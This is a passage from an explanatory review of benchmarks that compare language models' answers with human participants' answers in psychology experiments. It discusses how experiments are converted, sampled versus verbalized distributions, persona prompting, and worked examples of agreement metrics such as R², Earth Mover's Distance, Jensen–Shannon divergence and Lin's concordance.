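- practice trials, comprehension checks and feedback
- time limits and other constraints on presentation

For each point, the agents quote the relevant passage, give its location, and note any missing evidence. They also judge whether any difference could plausibly change how participants behave. A person must review their findings before they are final. The list covers most of the errors described above, but an agent can only compare the copy with materials that still exist. If the code is lost and the paper doesn't mention that the options were shuffled, the agent can't detect the shuffling.

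People who remember the experiment can sometimes fill these gaps. In the second layer, members of the CogGym team audited the converted experiments, and the team also asked the original authors to review them. Both groups answered the same three questions:

1. Are the instructions and framing identical to the original, or close enough?
2. If CogGym presents the stimuli or response options differently, could this affect how participants behave?
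3. Do the flow of the experiment and the assignment of trials to conditions match the original?

"Close enough" leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment. The CogGym team doesn't report how many original authors replied or how many errors the audits found. Some problems evidently remained, because the researchers left out experiments with known faults in scoring or stimulus delivery when they chose examples of severe disagreement between models and people.

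The side-by-side comparison also covers only the web page, not the model's prompt. The harness strips the instructions to plain text for the prompt, so if the original put a crucial word in bold or red, only the person sees the emphasis. A reviewer could approve the page without noticing this.

### Running the converted experiments on people

The most direct test of a converted experiment is to give it to new people and see whether they answer as the original participants did. The CogGym team picked 15 experiments at random, five each with text, images and video, and recruited 521 participants through Prolific, an online platform, with 30 to 67 people per experiment. The researchers compared the new averages with the original ones using R², which is 1 if two sets of averages rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. They did the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro's averages.

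| | New participants: mean R² (range) | Gemini 3.1 Pro: mean R² (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.89 (0.79 to 0.99) | 0.69 (0.39 to 0.95) |
| Images | 0.79 (0.73 to 0.89) | 0.68 (0.35 to 0.84) |
| Video | 0.84 (0.75 to 0.92) | 0.50 (0.15 to 0.90) |
| All 15 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The new participants' results are good evidence that these 15 web pages preserve the original experiments. If a page had shown the wrong pictures or reversed a question on some trials, the new averages would probably have followed a different pattern from the original ones. The lowest R² for the new participants was 0.73, so none of the 15 pages looks badly broken.

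Five of the 15 experiments account for about four fifths of the gap between the new participants and Gemini. In the other ten, the new participants scored only 0.07 higher on average. The two largest gaps are in video experiments, where the new participants scored 0.92 and 0.82 and Gemini scored 0.21 and 0.15.

In three experiments, Gemini came closer to the original averages than the new participants did. Its R² was 0.81 against their 0.80 in one image experiment, 0.78 against 0.75 in another, and 0.90 against 0.81 in a video experiment. The first two differences are tiny. Averages from 30 or 50 people also contain a good deal of chance variation, which lowers the new participants' R² even if the conversion is perfect. The new participants may also differ from the original ones, for example in age or where they live. So for some experiments, this test can't distinguish the model from a fresh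 sample of participants, and Gemini's lead in these three doesn't mean that it resembles people more than other people do.

The CogGym team concludes that the low agreement between models and people in these experiments is probably not the result of bad data or conversion. This is reasonable for the web pages but less well supported for the other 243 experiments. Suppose a rerun would always reveal a faulty conversion, and all 15 passed. If 45 of the 258 experiments were faulty, a random sample of 15 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. The rerun therefore makes widespread failure unlikely, but dozens of bad conversions could remain.

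A rerun can also miss some faults in the experiments it does cover. If a changed label raised everyone's ratings by 20 points on every trial, R² would stay the same, because it measures only whether the averages rise and fall together.

The rerun doesn't test the prompt, since none of the 521 participants saw it. In the two video experiments where Gemini did worst, the high human scores show that the page works, but not whether Gemini misjudged the events or had trouble with the video as the harness supplied it. To find out, researchers could vary the prompt as CognitivEval does, or give people the model's version, with plain text and a single trial each. If people's answers changed too, the prompt would be at least part of the cause.

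### Which experiments get converted at all

The choice of experiments for a benchmark matters even if every conversion is perfect. For HumanStudy-Bench, Liu and colleagues kept 12 of about 100 candidate studies, requiring each to be well documented, feasible to simulate and supported by later research. These requirements favour famous experiments, which are more likely to appear in models' training data.

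The CogGym team deliberately looked for experiments in which people perform close to the best possible level. This makes it less likely that a model differs from people just because it is more rational. But it also leaves out many of the classic experiments in which people make mistakes, so the collection isn't well suited to testing whether models make the same mistakes.

The format excludes other experiments, including some that show clear differences between models and people. In the horizon task, the gambling game that EML can't yet express, people explore more when they have more choices left. In Hou's data, they chose the less familiar option 10 percentage points more often in the longer games. Eight models, given the same histories, predicted changes of between −0.5 and 2.6 points. A benchmark without sequential tasks would miss this difference, and its average score might be higher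 as a result. It could also miss sequential tasks on which models closely resemble people, so we can't know in advance whether excluding these tasks raises or lowers the score.

The alternative is to start with the most important experiments. In *How to Build an Observatory for the Mind*, Popov and Oberauer complain that researchers who build a theory of some mental ability usually choose for themselves which findings to test it on. They want each field to agree on a list of key findings first. A dedicated institute would then collect data on all of them from the same large group of people, starting with a field such as memory or decision-making. They want to test theories of the human mind, but the list would also make a good benchmark for language models. They estimate that a thousand part-time participants would cost about $14 million a year, whereas CogGym can add an existing experiment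 in about an hour.

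## What counts as the model's answer

The human result for the ball trial comes from forty people, but a model is a single system with no group of respondents to average over. Researchers use four methods to get a comparable result from a model, and these can lead to very different conclusions about the same model.

The simplest method is to send the same prompt many times and collect the replies. The replies can differ because a language model produces each token by drawing at random from its probabilities for the next one. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities. A temperature of 1.0 leaves them unchanged, and lower values favour the most likely tokens more strongly.

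Researchers can also read the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling an answer, as Binz and colleagues do for the human responses in Psych-201. This requires access to the probabilities, and they used the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, whose developers publish the trained networks. The method is awkward for a model that reasons at length before answering, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model gives it.

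The third way is to ask for a verbalized distribution, the model's stated estimate of how a group of people would divide among the possible responses. CogGym's prompt for this begins with "Do not answer as one participant" and asks for a probability for each option, or for a set of points along the slider.

The fourth method is persona prompting, in which the researcher tells the model to answer as a person of a certain age and occupation, or with a certain life story. Replies from many personas make up a simulated sample. Researchers can combine personas with the other methods, for example by describing the participant and then reading the probabilities.

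Here are four invented results for the question of which event was most responsible. In this example, 70% of people chose the ball, 25% the switch and 5% the machine. All four results could come from the same model.

| | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sampled replies | The ball, ten times | What the model itself answers, and how consistently |
| Probability of a human response | 0.02 for a participant who chose the switch | How well the model predicts that participant |
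| Verbalized distribution | Ball 65%, switch 25%, machine 10% | What the model predicts about the group |
| Forty personas, one reply each | The ball from 36, the switch from 4 | How the replies depend on who is supposed to be answering |

### How little sampled replies vary

Wu and colleagues sampled each model repeatedly at temperature 1.0, put every response on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared the variation across a model's runs with the variation across people on the same item. The models' variation was 72% of the human level for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. A model can therefore track the human averages reasonably well while giving almost the same answer every time.

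The low percentages show that repeated runs of one model are a poor substitute for a sample of participants, because most of the human spread comes from differences between people. They aren't evidence that Claude Opus is more rigid than an individual person, because the experiments rarely ask anyone the same question ten times. One person who answered the ball question ten times, with no memory of the earlier attempts, would probably give similar ratings too.

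The variation that does appear in a model's answers may also have a different source from the variation among people's. In the trial with the pirates and the map, forty people gave an average rating of 82 out of 100 for how much the pirates already knew. In some runs, Gemini detected that the pirates had skipped a map close to their path, and it answered between 80 and 85. In the other runs, it answered between 20 and 30. The wide spread seems to come from differences in what Gemini detected in the picture, so it is little evidence that Gemini resembles people.

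Repeated sampling does the most harm when researchers compare whole distributions. If a model chooses the ball in every run, it has found the most popular human answer, but 30% of its answers are still in the wrong place. Wu and colleagues scored Gemini 3.1 Pro both ways, using distributional divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1:

| | Verbalized distribution (median) | Ten sampled replies (median) | Experiments in which sampling scored worse |
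|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.11 | 0.29 | 91% |
| Images | 0.14 | 0.29 | 88% |
| Video | 0.23 | 0.34 | 78% |

For comparison, a program that ignores the question and spreads its answers evenly over the scale averages 0.28 on the text experiments. Gemini's sampled replies are about as far from people's answers as that program's are, even though its average ratings rise and fall with theirs. Part of the increase comes from having only ten replies, since ten randomly chosen people wouldn't match the full sample exactly either. But most of the models' replies also vary far less than people's do, and more runs wouldn't change that.

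Neither raising the temperature nor mixing models seems to help. Liu and colleagues ran one model, Mistral Small Creative, through HumanStudy-Bench at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. Its agreement with the human findings hardly changed, and with no role in the prompt it was 0.26 at both the lowest and highest temperatures. They also tried to create a more varied group by having a randomly chosen one of ten models answer each trial. This mixture also scored about 0.26, below almost all of the individual models, so the models apparently don't disagree in the way that people do. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' differing habits interfere with each other and dilute the effect that the experiment is meant to detect.

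### Asking the model about people

Wu and colleagues took the idea of a verbalized distribution from Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024). That paper, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, began with an imaginary biased coin. The prompt gave the chance of heads and told the model to simulate a flip. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the model should give "H" a probability of 0.6. The models' probabilities were often far off, even though the prompt included the right number. The models did much better when they wrote out thirty flips in a single reply or stated the percentages.

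The main test used real survey data. The models had to reproduce how groups such as Democrats, women or people from a particular country answered questions about politics and values. For a less political topic, 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The score is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the model's distribution to match the group's, so lower is better.

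| | Stated percentages | Thirty answers in one reply | Probabilities of the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.23 | 0.33 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.25 | 0.31 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

An even spread over the options scores 0.36. All three models with results in the last column did worse than that when the researchers read their probabilities, but much better than that when the models stated percentages. Researchers who used only probabilities would have concluded that GPT-4 was poor at predicting how these groups think.

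Overconfidence accounted for much of GPT-4's poor score. When Meister and colleagues mathematically made its extreme probabilities less extreme, its score improved from 0.55 to 0.27. The same adjustment improved Llama 3's score only from 0.50 to 0.47, so its probabilities had a more basic problem than overconfidence.

Every model had a larger error when it wrote out thirty answers than when it stated percentages, by 9% for GPT-3.5 and 44% for Claude Opus. Meister and colleagues call this difference the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Some of it is unavoidable, because thirty answers drawn from the real human distribution would still have an average error of 0.12. These models are old, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in CogGym follow the same pattern.

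The scores average over two kinds of prompt, one of which included the group's real answers to the five most similar questions. Some of the models' knowledge about the group therefore came from the prompt rather than from training. Someone with no data on a group should expect less accurate estimates.

### Knowledge about people or resemblance to them

The name "knowledge-to-simulation gap" suggests an objection to using verbalized distributions at all. Verbalized distributions show what a model can report about people, and a system can report accurately on people without being like them. A model could state exactly what share of people give each answer to the bat puzzle and still solve it correctly every time. Its distributional divergence would be zero even though its reasoning wasn't human-like.

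People can also estimate a group's answers without sharing its views. For example, a Democrat can correctly guess how many Republicans support a policy without supporting it. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate how the groups in two of their three datasets had answered, and the workers often didn't belong to those groups.

The objection is right about what the method measures, but whether that matters depends on what the method is used for. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether opinion polls measure something that already exists or forecast something that hasn't happened yet. Recht is baffled by the enthusiasm for replacing survey respondents with models, but accepts that it's possible to forecast an election without talking to people. A verbalized distribution is a forecast in this sense. A researcher deciding whether an experiment is worth running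 can use it if such forecasts tend to be accurate, however the model produces them.

The best-known evidence that such forecasts can be accurate comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, so the collection isn't limited to results interesting enough to publish. GPT-4 received a description of a respondent, the message or story from one condition, and the survey question, and estimated the response. The predicted effect was the difference between two conditions in the average estimate over many such respondents. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

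*Nature* published the final version in 2026, with Ashokkumar as first author. It covers 469 effects and almost 120,000 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization of the results can't explain it. On a second collection of 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, the predictions were less accurate but still comparable to those of experts.

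The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, which a correlation can't reveal. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that a model may correctly predict that one message will work better than another and still be wrong about whether the difference is worth having. He also notes that combining the model's predictions with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

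Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked models directly for the sizes of 889 effects instead of simulating respondents. The effects come from 39 papers whose results came out in 2026, after the models' training data ended. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, and its forecasts were substantially better than assuming no effect or the average effect of the other papers.

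Accurate forecasts of how participants respond don't show that the models resemble them. The human forecasters in the 70 experiments did about as well as GPT-4 by knowing or guessing how other people would react, so it would be odd to count the same success as resemblance when a model achieves it.

The other readings don't purely measure resemblance either. A base model only predicts text, so its own answer and its prediction of a person's answer are the same. An assistant model could in principle keep the two apart, but CogGym's standard prompt tells it that it is a participant in an experiment. If it then rates the ball at 72, that could be its own judgment or its guess at what a participant would say.

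Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sampled replies and verbalized distributions "probe distinct quantities". Of CogGym's two main scores, R² uses sampled replies and distributional divergence uses verbalized distributions. A good divergence score therefore doesn't confirm a good R². A developer could improve the divergence score by teaching a model more about how people answer, without changing any judgment the model makes when it answers for itself.

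### Do personas help?

GPT-4 received descriptions of respondents in the 70 experiments, but that study's main correlation doesn't show whether the descriptions made any difference. Two of the large comparisons tested personas directly, and their results seem to conflict.

Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript in Psych-201, with questions such as "What is your age?" and the participant's real answers. The interview covered age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where that information existed. They measured whether adding the interview made the model assign more probability to that person's responses. The effect sizes ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, on a scale where researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. The result was the same for base models and assistants, and for experiments on development, in which age is known to matter.

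Liu and colleagues compared four designs in HumanStudy-Bench. The score is the probability that the simulated and human data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists.

| Design | What the prompt adds | Average score of ten models | Models that beat their own blank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Nothing | 0.34 | |
| Role-play | An instruction to act as a human participant | 0.32 | 4 |
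| Demographic | Details such as age, gender and occupation, matched to the original sample | 0.39 | 9 |
| Backstory | The same details with a life history and personality | 0.40 | 9 |

Demographic details helped nine of the ten models, although three of them gained only about 0.01 or less. Mistral Small Creative had the largest absolute gain, followed by Gemini 3 Flash, which went from 0.37 to 0.50. A full life story was no better than the basic details overall, and it made both of those models worse.

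The bare instruction to act as a human cut Mistral Small Creative's score from 0.26 to 0.13. Liu and colleagues suspect that the instruction leads some models to overestimate how rational people are. If so, it makes these models rely on a mistaken picture of people in general.

Every model scored below 0.5 with every design, which is lower than simulated data that favoured neither conclusion would score. Personas may have helped partly by reducing refusals. Models refused to answer 4.8% of the time with the blank prompt, compared with 0.3% when they had a backstory.

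The two findings are compatible because Binz and colleagues scored predictions of individuals, while Liu and colleagues scored differences between groups. Suppose people over 60 rate the ball's responsibility 4 points higher on average than younger people, but ratings within each age group have a standard deviation of 20. If half the sample is over 60, age accounts for only about 1% of the variation between people, so a model that used age perfectly would barely improve its predictions of individuals' ratings. The model can probably also predict a person's ratings better from their earlier responses in the transcript than from their age.

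A simulation can reproduce a group effect even if it gets every individual's answer wrong. Shuffling the simulated answers among the participants in each condition wouldn't change the conditions' averages or the difference between them, but the answers would no longer match the people. HumanStudy-Bench has no individual human answers, so it couldn't detect the mismatch. Personas might improve its scores just by making the simulated participants differ from each other, whether or not a particular persona answers as its real counterpart would.

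Richer descriptions haven't clearly solved the problem for individuals. A digital twin is a model given extensive personal information about one real person so that it can answer as that person would. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* describes the hope that this information will restore the variety that plain models lack. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that a recent study found digital twins do not yet reproduce the views of the people they represent.

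*Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions* does report some success. It also raises the possibility that this success comes from rich but biased information in the training text, which is a version of the objection to verbalized distributions.

Personas can distort groups too. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulating survey respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal. The low variability of sampled replies could produce both errors. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time it plays a 65-year-old Republican man, almost all the variation in the simulated sample comes from differences between the persona descriptions, and people who share a description appear to agree far more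 than they really do.

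## How agreement with people is measured

The large comparisons use metrics that each measure a different kind of resemblance. CogGym uses R² and distributional divergence, Psych-201 uses negative log-likelihood, and HumanStudy-Bench uses the Probability Alignment Score and the Effect Consistency Score.

### R²: do the averages rise and fall together?

Suppose four trials have human averages of 20, 40, 60 and 80. The mean of the four is 50, so the trials lie 30 below it, 10 below, 10 above and 30 above. Call these distances h, and call the distances of the model's four answers from their own mean m. Then:

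R² = (sum of h × m)² / (sum of h² × sum of m²)

R² is the square of the Pearson correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. If a model answers 30, 70, 50 and 90, its mean is 60 and its distances from that mean are −30, 10, −10 and 30. Multiplying each of these by the matching distance for people's answers and adding the products gives 1,600. The squared distances add up to 2,000 for the model and 2,000 for people, so r is 0.8 and R² is 0.64. R² is below 1 because the model rates the second trial above the third, while people rate the third above the second.

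| Model's answers | R² | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 70, 50, 90 | 0.64 | 15 |
| 45, 50, 55, 60 | 1 | 15 |
| 80, 60, 40, 20 | 1 | 40 |

The model that answers 45, 50, 55 and 60 shrinks every difference between trials to a quarter of its real size, and it still gets a perfect score. So does the model that answers 80, 60, 40 and 20, which has everything backwards. Dividing by the sum of m² removes the scale of the model's answers, and squaring removes the direction. A researcher who reported r instead would at least see −1 for the backwards model. (R² can also mean a different quantity, one minus the squared errors as a share of the human variance. That version gives these two models 0.425 and −3.)

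Disregarding scale can be reasonable, depending on the research question. People and models may use a slider differently, and a researcher who wants to know which features of a situation affect blame may not care whether the ratings run from 20 to 80 or from 45 to 60. The range does matter to a researcher who wants to predict how large a difference an experiment will find.

For multiple-choice questions, Wu and colleagues treat each option as a data point. In the ball example, 70% of people chose the ball, 25% the switch and 5% the machine. A model that chose the ball every time would still score 0.91 on this question alone.

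Pooling can also overstate how well a model agrees with people. Wu and colleagues calculate one R² for each type of answer in an experiment, and a type can include different questions if they use the same scale. They average these values over the types of answer, then over experiments. Suppose people's averages on three trials are 80, 85 and 90 for one question and 10, 15 and 20 for another. A model that answers 90, 85 and 80 to the first question and 20, 15 and 10 to the second ranks the trials in reverse order on both. Its pooled R² is still 0.95, because its ratings, like people's, are much higher for the first question than for the second.

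### Distances between distributions

If half the people rate an item 20 and the other half rate it 80, the average is 50. A model that always answers 50 matches the average but no person's rating. To detect this, researchers compare the full distribution of the model's answers with that of people's answers on each item.

For sliders, Wu and colleagues use the Earth Mover's Distance. Imagine each distribution as piles of earth along the scale. The distance is how far the earth has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other by the shortest route. Here, half the earth moves from 20 to 50 and half from 80 to 50, so the average is 30 points. Dividing by the length of the scale, 100, gives 0.30. As a formula:

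EMD = (1 / length of scale) × ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

F(x) is the share of people who answered x or lower, and G(x) is the corresponding share for the model. In the example, F and G differ by 0.5 between 20 and 80 and are equal elsewhere, so the integral is 0.5 × 60 = 30.

Unlike R², this distance gets worse if the model compresses or reverses the scale. But a model that always answered 20 would score 0.30, because half the answers would have to move 60 points and the rest would stay where they are. That is the same score as the model that always answers 50, even though 20 matches half the participants and 50 matches none. When people are divided, a program that ignores the question can also score better than a model that always gives the same answer. Here, a program that spread its answers evenly from 0 to 100 would score 0.13.

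Moving earth makes no sense when the options have no order, because the switch is no nearer to the ball than the machine is. For these questions, Wu and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p is the share of people who chose an option, q is the model's share and a is the average of the two, then:

JSD = ½ × sum of p log₂(p/a) + ½ × sum of q log₂(q/a)

Each distribution's sum covers all the options, and options with a share of zero in that distribution add nothing. For the ball question, the people's shares are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A model that always chooses the ball has shares of 1, 0 and 0, so the averages are 0.85, 0.125 and 0.025. The first sum is about 0.10 and the second about 0.23, which gives a divergence of about 0.17. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common.

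Some researchers take the square root of the divergence and call it the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.41 in this example. The square root makes small disagreements look much larger, which gives multiple-choice questions more influence relative to sliders. Wu and colleagues use "divergence" when they define their score and "distance" when they describe their random baseline. Anyone comparing these scores with another study's should check the code to see which measure it uses.

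Both measures also discard information about who gave which answer. Suppose half the people answer 20 and half answer 80 on each of two trials. The same people might answer 20 both times, or everyone might switch sides. These would be very different findings about how people judge, but each trial's distribution would be the same in both cases. Because the model estimates the distribution for each question separately, CogGym's verbalized distributions can't show whether the model distinguishes these cases.

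### How well people agree with each other

A model can't be expected to match the human averages perfectly, because those averages depend partly on who happened to take part. To estimate how much they vary for this reason, researchers split the participants into two random halves, average each half's answers for every item, and correlate the two sets of averages. Wu and colleagues do this 100 times per experiment and use the mean correlation as the split-half reliability.

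Classical test theory, the standard theory of measurement error, relates this number to the full sample. It treats each observed average as a true value plus noise. Suppose the true averages have a variance of 80 across trials, and the noise in an average from half the participants has a variance of 20. The two halves share the true values but not the noise, so their expected correlation is 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.80. *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs*, a neuroscience paper, uses the same reasoning for repeated brain recordings.

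The full sample has twice as many people, so the noise variance falls to 10. Two full samples would therefore correlate at 80 / 90, or about 0.89. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same answer without anyone having to know the variances:

corrected r = 2r / (1 + r) = 1.6 / 1.8 = 0.89

Wu and colleagues square this correlation to put it on the same scale as a model's R², which gives 0.79. That is the expected R² between the original sample and a new sample of the same size. A model's expected R² could be higher, because its predictions don't have to include the noise of a second sample. If a model gave people's true averages exactly, only the original sample would contain noise. The expected correlation would then be the square root of 80 / 90, which is 0.94, and the expected R² would be 0.89.

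| What is compared, if the split-half correlation is 0.80 | Expected correlation | Expected R² |
|---|---|---|
| One half of the participants with the other half | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| The full sample with a new sample of the same size | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| The full sample with people's true averages | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| One participant with people's true averages, if there are 40 participants | 0.41 | 0.17 |

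CogGym's reference is therefore conservative, as Wu and colleagues say. *Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations* also takes the corrected correlation, 0.89 in this example, as the upper limit for a model. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* instead multiplies the reliabilities of the two things being compared and takes the square root, which gives 0.94 for a model without noise. If the model's averages were noisy, with a reliability of 0.95, the expected R² would fall from 0.89 to about 0.84.

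The choice makes little practical difference in CogGym because people's averages are very reliable. The references are 0.93 for text, 0.95 for images and 0.92 for video. A model that gave the true averages should score only slightly higher, at about 0.96 or 0.97.

The references also don't cover the whole collection, which matters more. The calculation needs at least ten individual answers for each judgment, and Wu and colleagues could do it for only 172 of the 258 experiments, including 80 of the 91 text experiments but only 33 of the 82 image experiments. In the experiments without references, people's averages may be less reliable. The experiments with references are also a different mix from the full collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro's R² for video is 0.43 over all the experiments but only 0.23 over the 62 with enough individual data, so comparing 0.43 with the reference of 0.92 makes Gemini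 look closer to people than a comparison on the same experiments would.

As the last row of the table shows, a model can fall below the human reference, meaning it is less like the group than a second group would be, and still be more like the group than a typical person is. With 40 participants, each half has 20, so a noise variance of 20 in the half's average means a variance of 400 in one person's ratings. That person's expected R² with the true averages is 80 / 480, or 0.17. A model with an R² of 0.5 would be far below the human reference of 0.79 but would still track the group's averages much better than a typical member of the group. At CogGym's text reference of 0.93, the same arithmetic gives a typical person an R² of roughly 0.4, assuming 40 people per item.

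The divergence between halves is 0.05 for text and 0.07 for images and video, which gives models a low target. Wu and colleagues call these values a floor, but a model that stated the true distribution could score lower, because only the human sample would contain noise.

Some researchers divide a model's score by the human ceiling to get a percentage. This percentage becomes unstable when the ceiling is low. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* set a minimum value for the ceiling, without which some corrected correlations would have exceeded 1. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the human reference next to the models' uncorrected scores.

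### What guessing scores

R² can't be negative, so even random answers score above 0 on average. For their random baseline, Wu and colleagues drew a random point on each slider and a random option for each choice, repeated this 1,000 times, and scored the results the same way they scored a model's answers. The average R² was 0.07 for text, 0.05 for images and 0.03 for video.

If the model's ratings are unrelated to people's, the expected R² is 1 / (n − 1), where n is the number of items. This is 0.05 with 21 items but 0.33 with four, so a moderately high R² from only a few items is weak evidence that the model agrees with people. R² is undefined for a model that gives every item the same rating, because every m is then zero and the formula divides by zero.

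The baseline for divergence is an even spread of answers over the scale or the options, which scores 0.28 for text, 0.26 for images and 0.29 for video. The useful range is therefore much narrower than 0 to 1, and a text score of 0.14 is about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

An even spread is also an easy baseline to beat, because people don't use sliders evenly. A program that only reproduced their general habits, such as a preference for the ends or the middle, could score better without using the stimuli at all. Beating the random baseline on divergence therefore doesn't show that a model understood the question.

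### Predicting each person's response

Binz and colleagues combine the probabilities that a model gives to people's actual responses into one score, the negative log-likelihood. For N responses:

NLL = −(1 / N) × sum of ln(probability of each response)

If a response consists of several tokens, they add the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities before averaging. Suppose a model gave three people's responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, so the score is their average, 1.07. A model that gave all three responses a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69, which is better. The third response adds more to the first model's total than the other two combined, because the model gave it a probability of only 0.1.

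The penalty for misplaced confidence is easy to see on the ball question, where people's choices split 70%, 25% and 5%:

| Model's probabilities for the ball, switch and machine | Expected negative log-likelihood | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.75 | 70% |
| One third each | 1.10 | 33% |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.40 | 70% |

The confident model in the last row assigns the highest probability to the most popular answer, yet its log-likelihood is worse than that of a model that guesses at random. A poor log-likelihood can therefore mean that a model favors a less popular answer, or that it assigns too much probability to the most popular one. To help distinguish these cases, Binz and colleagues also calculated accuracy, the share of people who gave the response that the model rated most likely.

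The best possible score on this question is 0.75, not 0, because even a model that knew the exact percentages couldn't tell which person would choose the switch. This makes raw scores hard to interpret. The best model on Psych-201, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.21 per response. Psych-201 includes choices between two keys, for which that would be very poor, and tasks in which people say the first word that comes to mind, for which it would be very good. Judging how much a better model could lower the 1.557 requires an estimate of how predictable people are in each experiment.

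Binz and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by comparing models with each other. For each experiment, they divide the difference between two models' scores by the standard deviation of the scores. This gives an effect size, or Cohen's d, which they average over experiments. Tasks with long, unpredictable responses therefore don't dominate the comparison. The result shows which of two models predicts people better but not how close either comes to the best possible prediction.

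### Reaching the same conclusion

HumanStudy-Bench compares the conclusions that human and simulated answers lead to, rather than the answers themselves. To calculate the Probability Alignment Score, Liu and colleagues convert the results of each study's statistical tests, for people and for the simulation, into Bayes factors. A Bayes factor, B, is how many times more probable the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the effect exists is B / (1 + B). A Bayes factor of 9 gives 0.9, and one of 0.25 gives 0.2. With H for the human probability and A for the simulated one:

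PAS = H × A + (1 − H) × (1 − A)

The score is the probability that both samples come from populations with the effect, plus the probability that neither does. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, it is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. If H is 0.5, meaning the human evidence is ambiguous, the score is 0.5 whatever the model does.

The method also avoids a hard cut-off. Under the usual rule, a result with a p-value of 0.049 is significant and one with 0.051 is not, although the evidence is nearly the same.

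Liu and colleagues illustrate the score with the false consensus effect, people's tendency to think that others would choose as they do. The human data favour the effect by about a hundred million to one, so H is almost exactly 1. A simulation with a Bayes factor of 0.15 has an A of 0.13, and the formula gives a score of 0.13. (Liu and colleagues print 0.20, which seems to be a slip.)

The formula as written would reward a model that showed a strong effect in the wrong direction. The software therefore distinguishes between a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect. It multiplies the human and simulated probabilities for each outcome and adds the products, so a clearly reversed effect scores near 0. This also means that ambiguous human evidence no longer guarantees a score of 0.5. If the human data equally supported a positive effect and no effect, a model with a clear negative effect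 would score 0.

The benchmark includes only well-established effects, so H is usually close to 1 and the score is roughly A, the probability that the simulated participants show the effect. A model that exaggerates every effect tenfold can therefore score very well. The number of simulated participants also matters, because a tiny difference becomes strong evidence if the sample is large enough. Liu and colleagues therefore simulate exactly as many participants as the original study had.

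The method for combining several tests of one finding gives extra weight to extreme scores. It transforms the scores before averaging them, so scores of 0.50 and 0.99 combine to 0.91, whereas their ordinary average is 0.745.

A stricter test checks whether the simulated effects differ statistically from the human ones. Every model's effects did, with p below 0.001, so the test can't rank the models.

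### Getting the size of the effects right

The Effect Consistency Score adds the missing information about size. Liu and colleagues convert each result to Cohen's d, which in a simple experiment is the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of the answers. They then compare the human and simulated effects using Lin's concordance correlation:

ECS = r × 2 s₁ s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (difference between the means)²)

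Here r is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of effects, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. The fraction is 1 only if both sets have the same mean and standard deviation.

Suppose four human effects are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a model's effects are all twice as large. The correlation is 1, but the fraction is 0.40, so the model scores 0.40. If its effects were ten times too large, it would score 0.04. The score would therefore penalize the error in GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiments, which correlated well with the real effects but were about twice their size. It would also distinguish between the models that R² couldn't. On the four slider trials, the same formula gives 0.47 for the model that answers 45, 50, 55 and 60, and −1 for the one that has everything backwards.

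Liu and colleagues estimate that a simulation matching the true human effects exactly would score about 0.93 rather than 1, because of sampling noise in the original studies.

A model can get a low Effect Consistency Score even when its averages match people's. Suppose the ratings in two conditions differ by 10 points for both people and the model, but the standard deviation is 20 for people's ratings and 4 for the model's. Cohen's d is then 0.5 for people and 2.5 for the model. Many models give nearly the same answer every time, which could easily inflate their effect sizes. This would lower the Effect Consistency Score but probably raise the Probability Alignment Score, because less noise makes the evidence for an effect stronger.

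### When the measures disagree

In the latest version of HumanStudy-Bench, where some scores differ from those in earlier versions, Gemini 3 Flash with demographic details had the highest Probability Alignment Score of the 40 combinations of model and prompt. GPT-5 Nano with no added role was in the bottom quarter. On effect sizes, GPT-5 Nano came second and Gemini was well behind:

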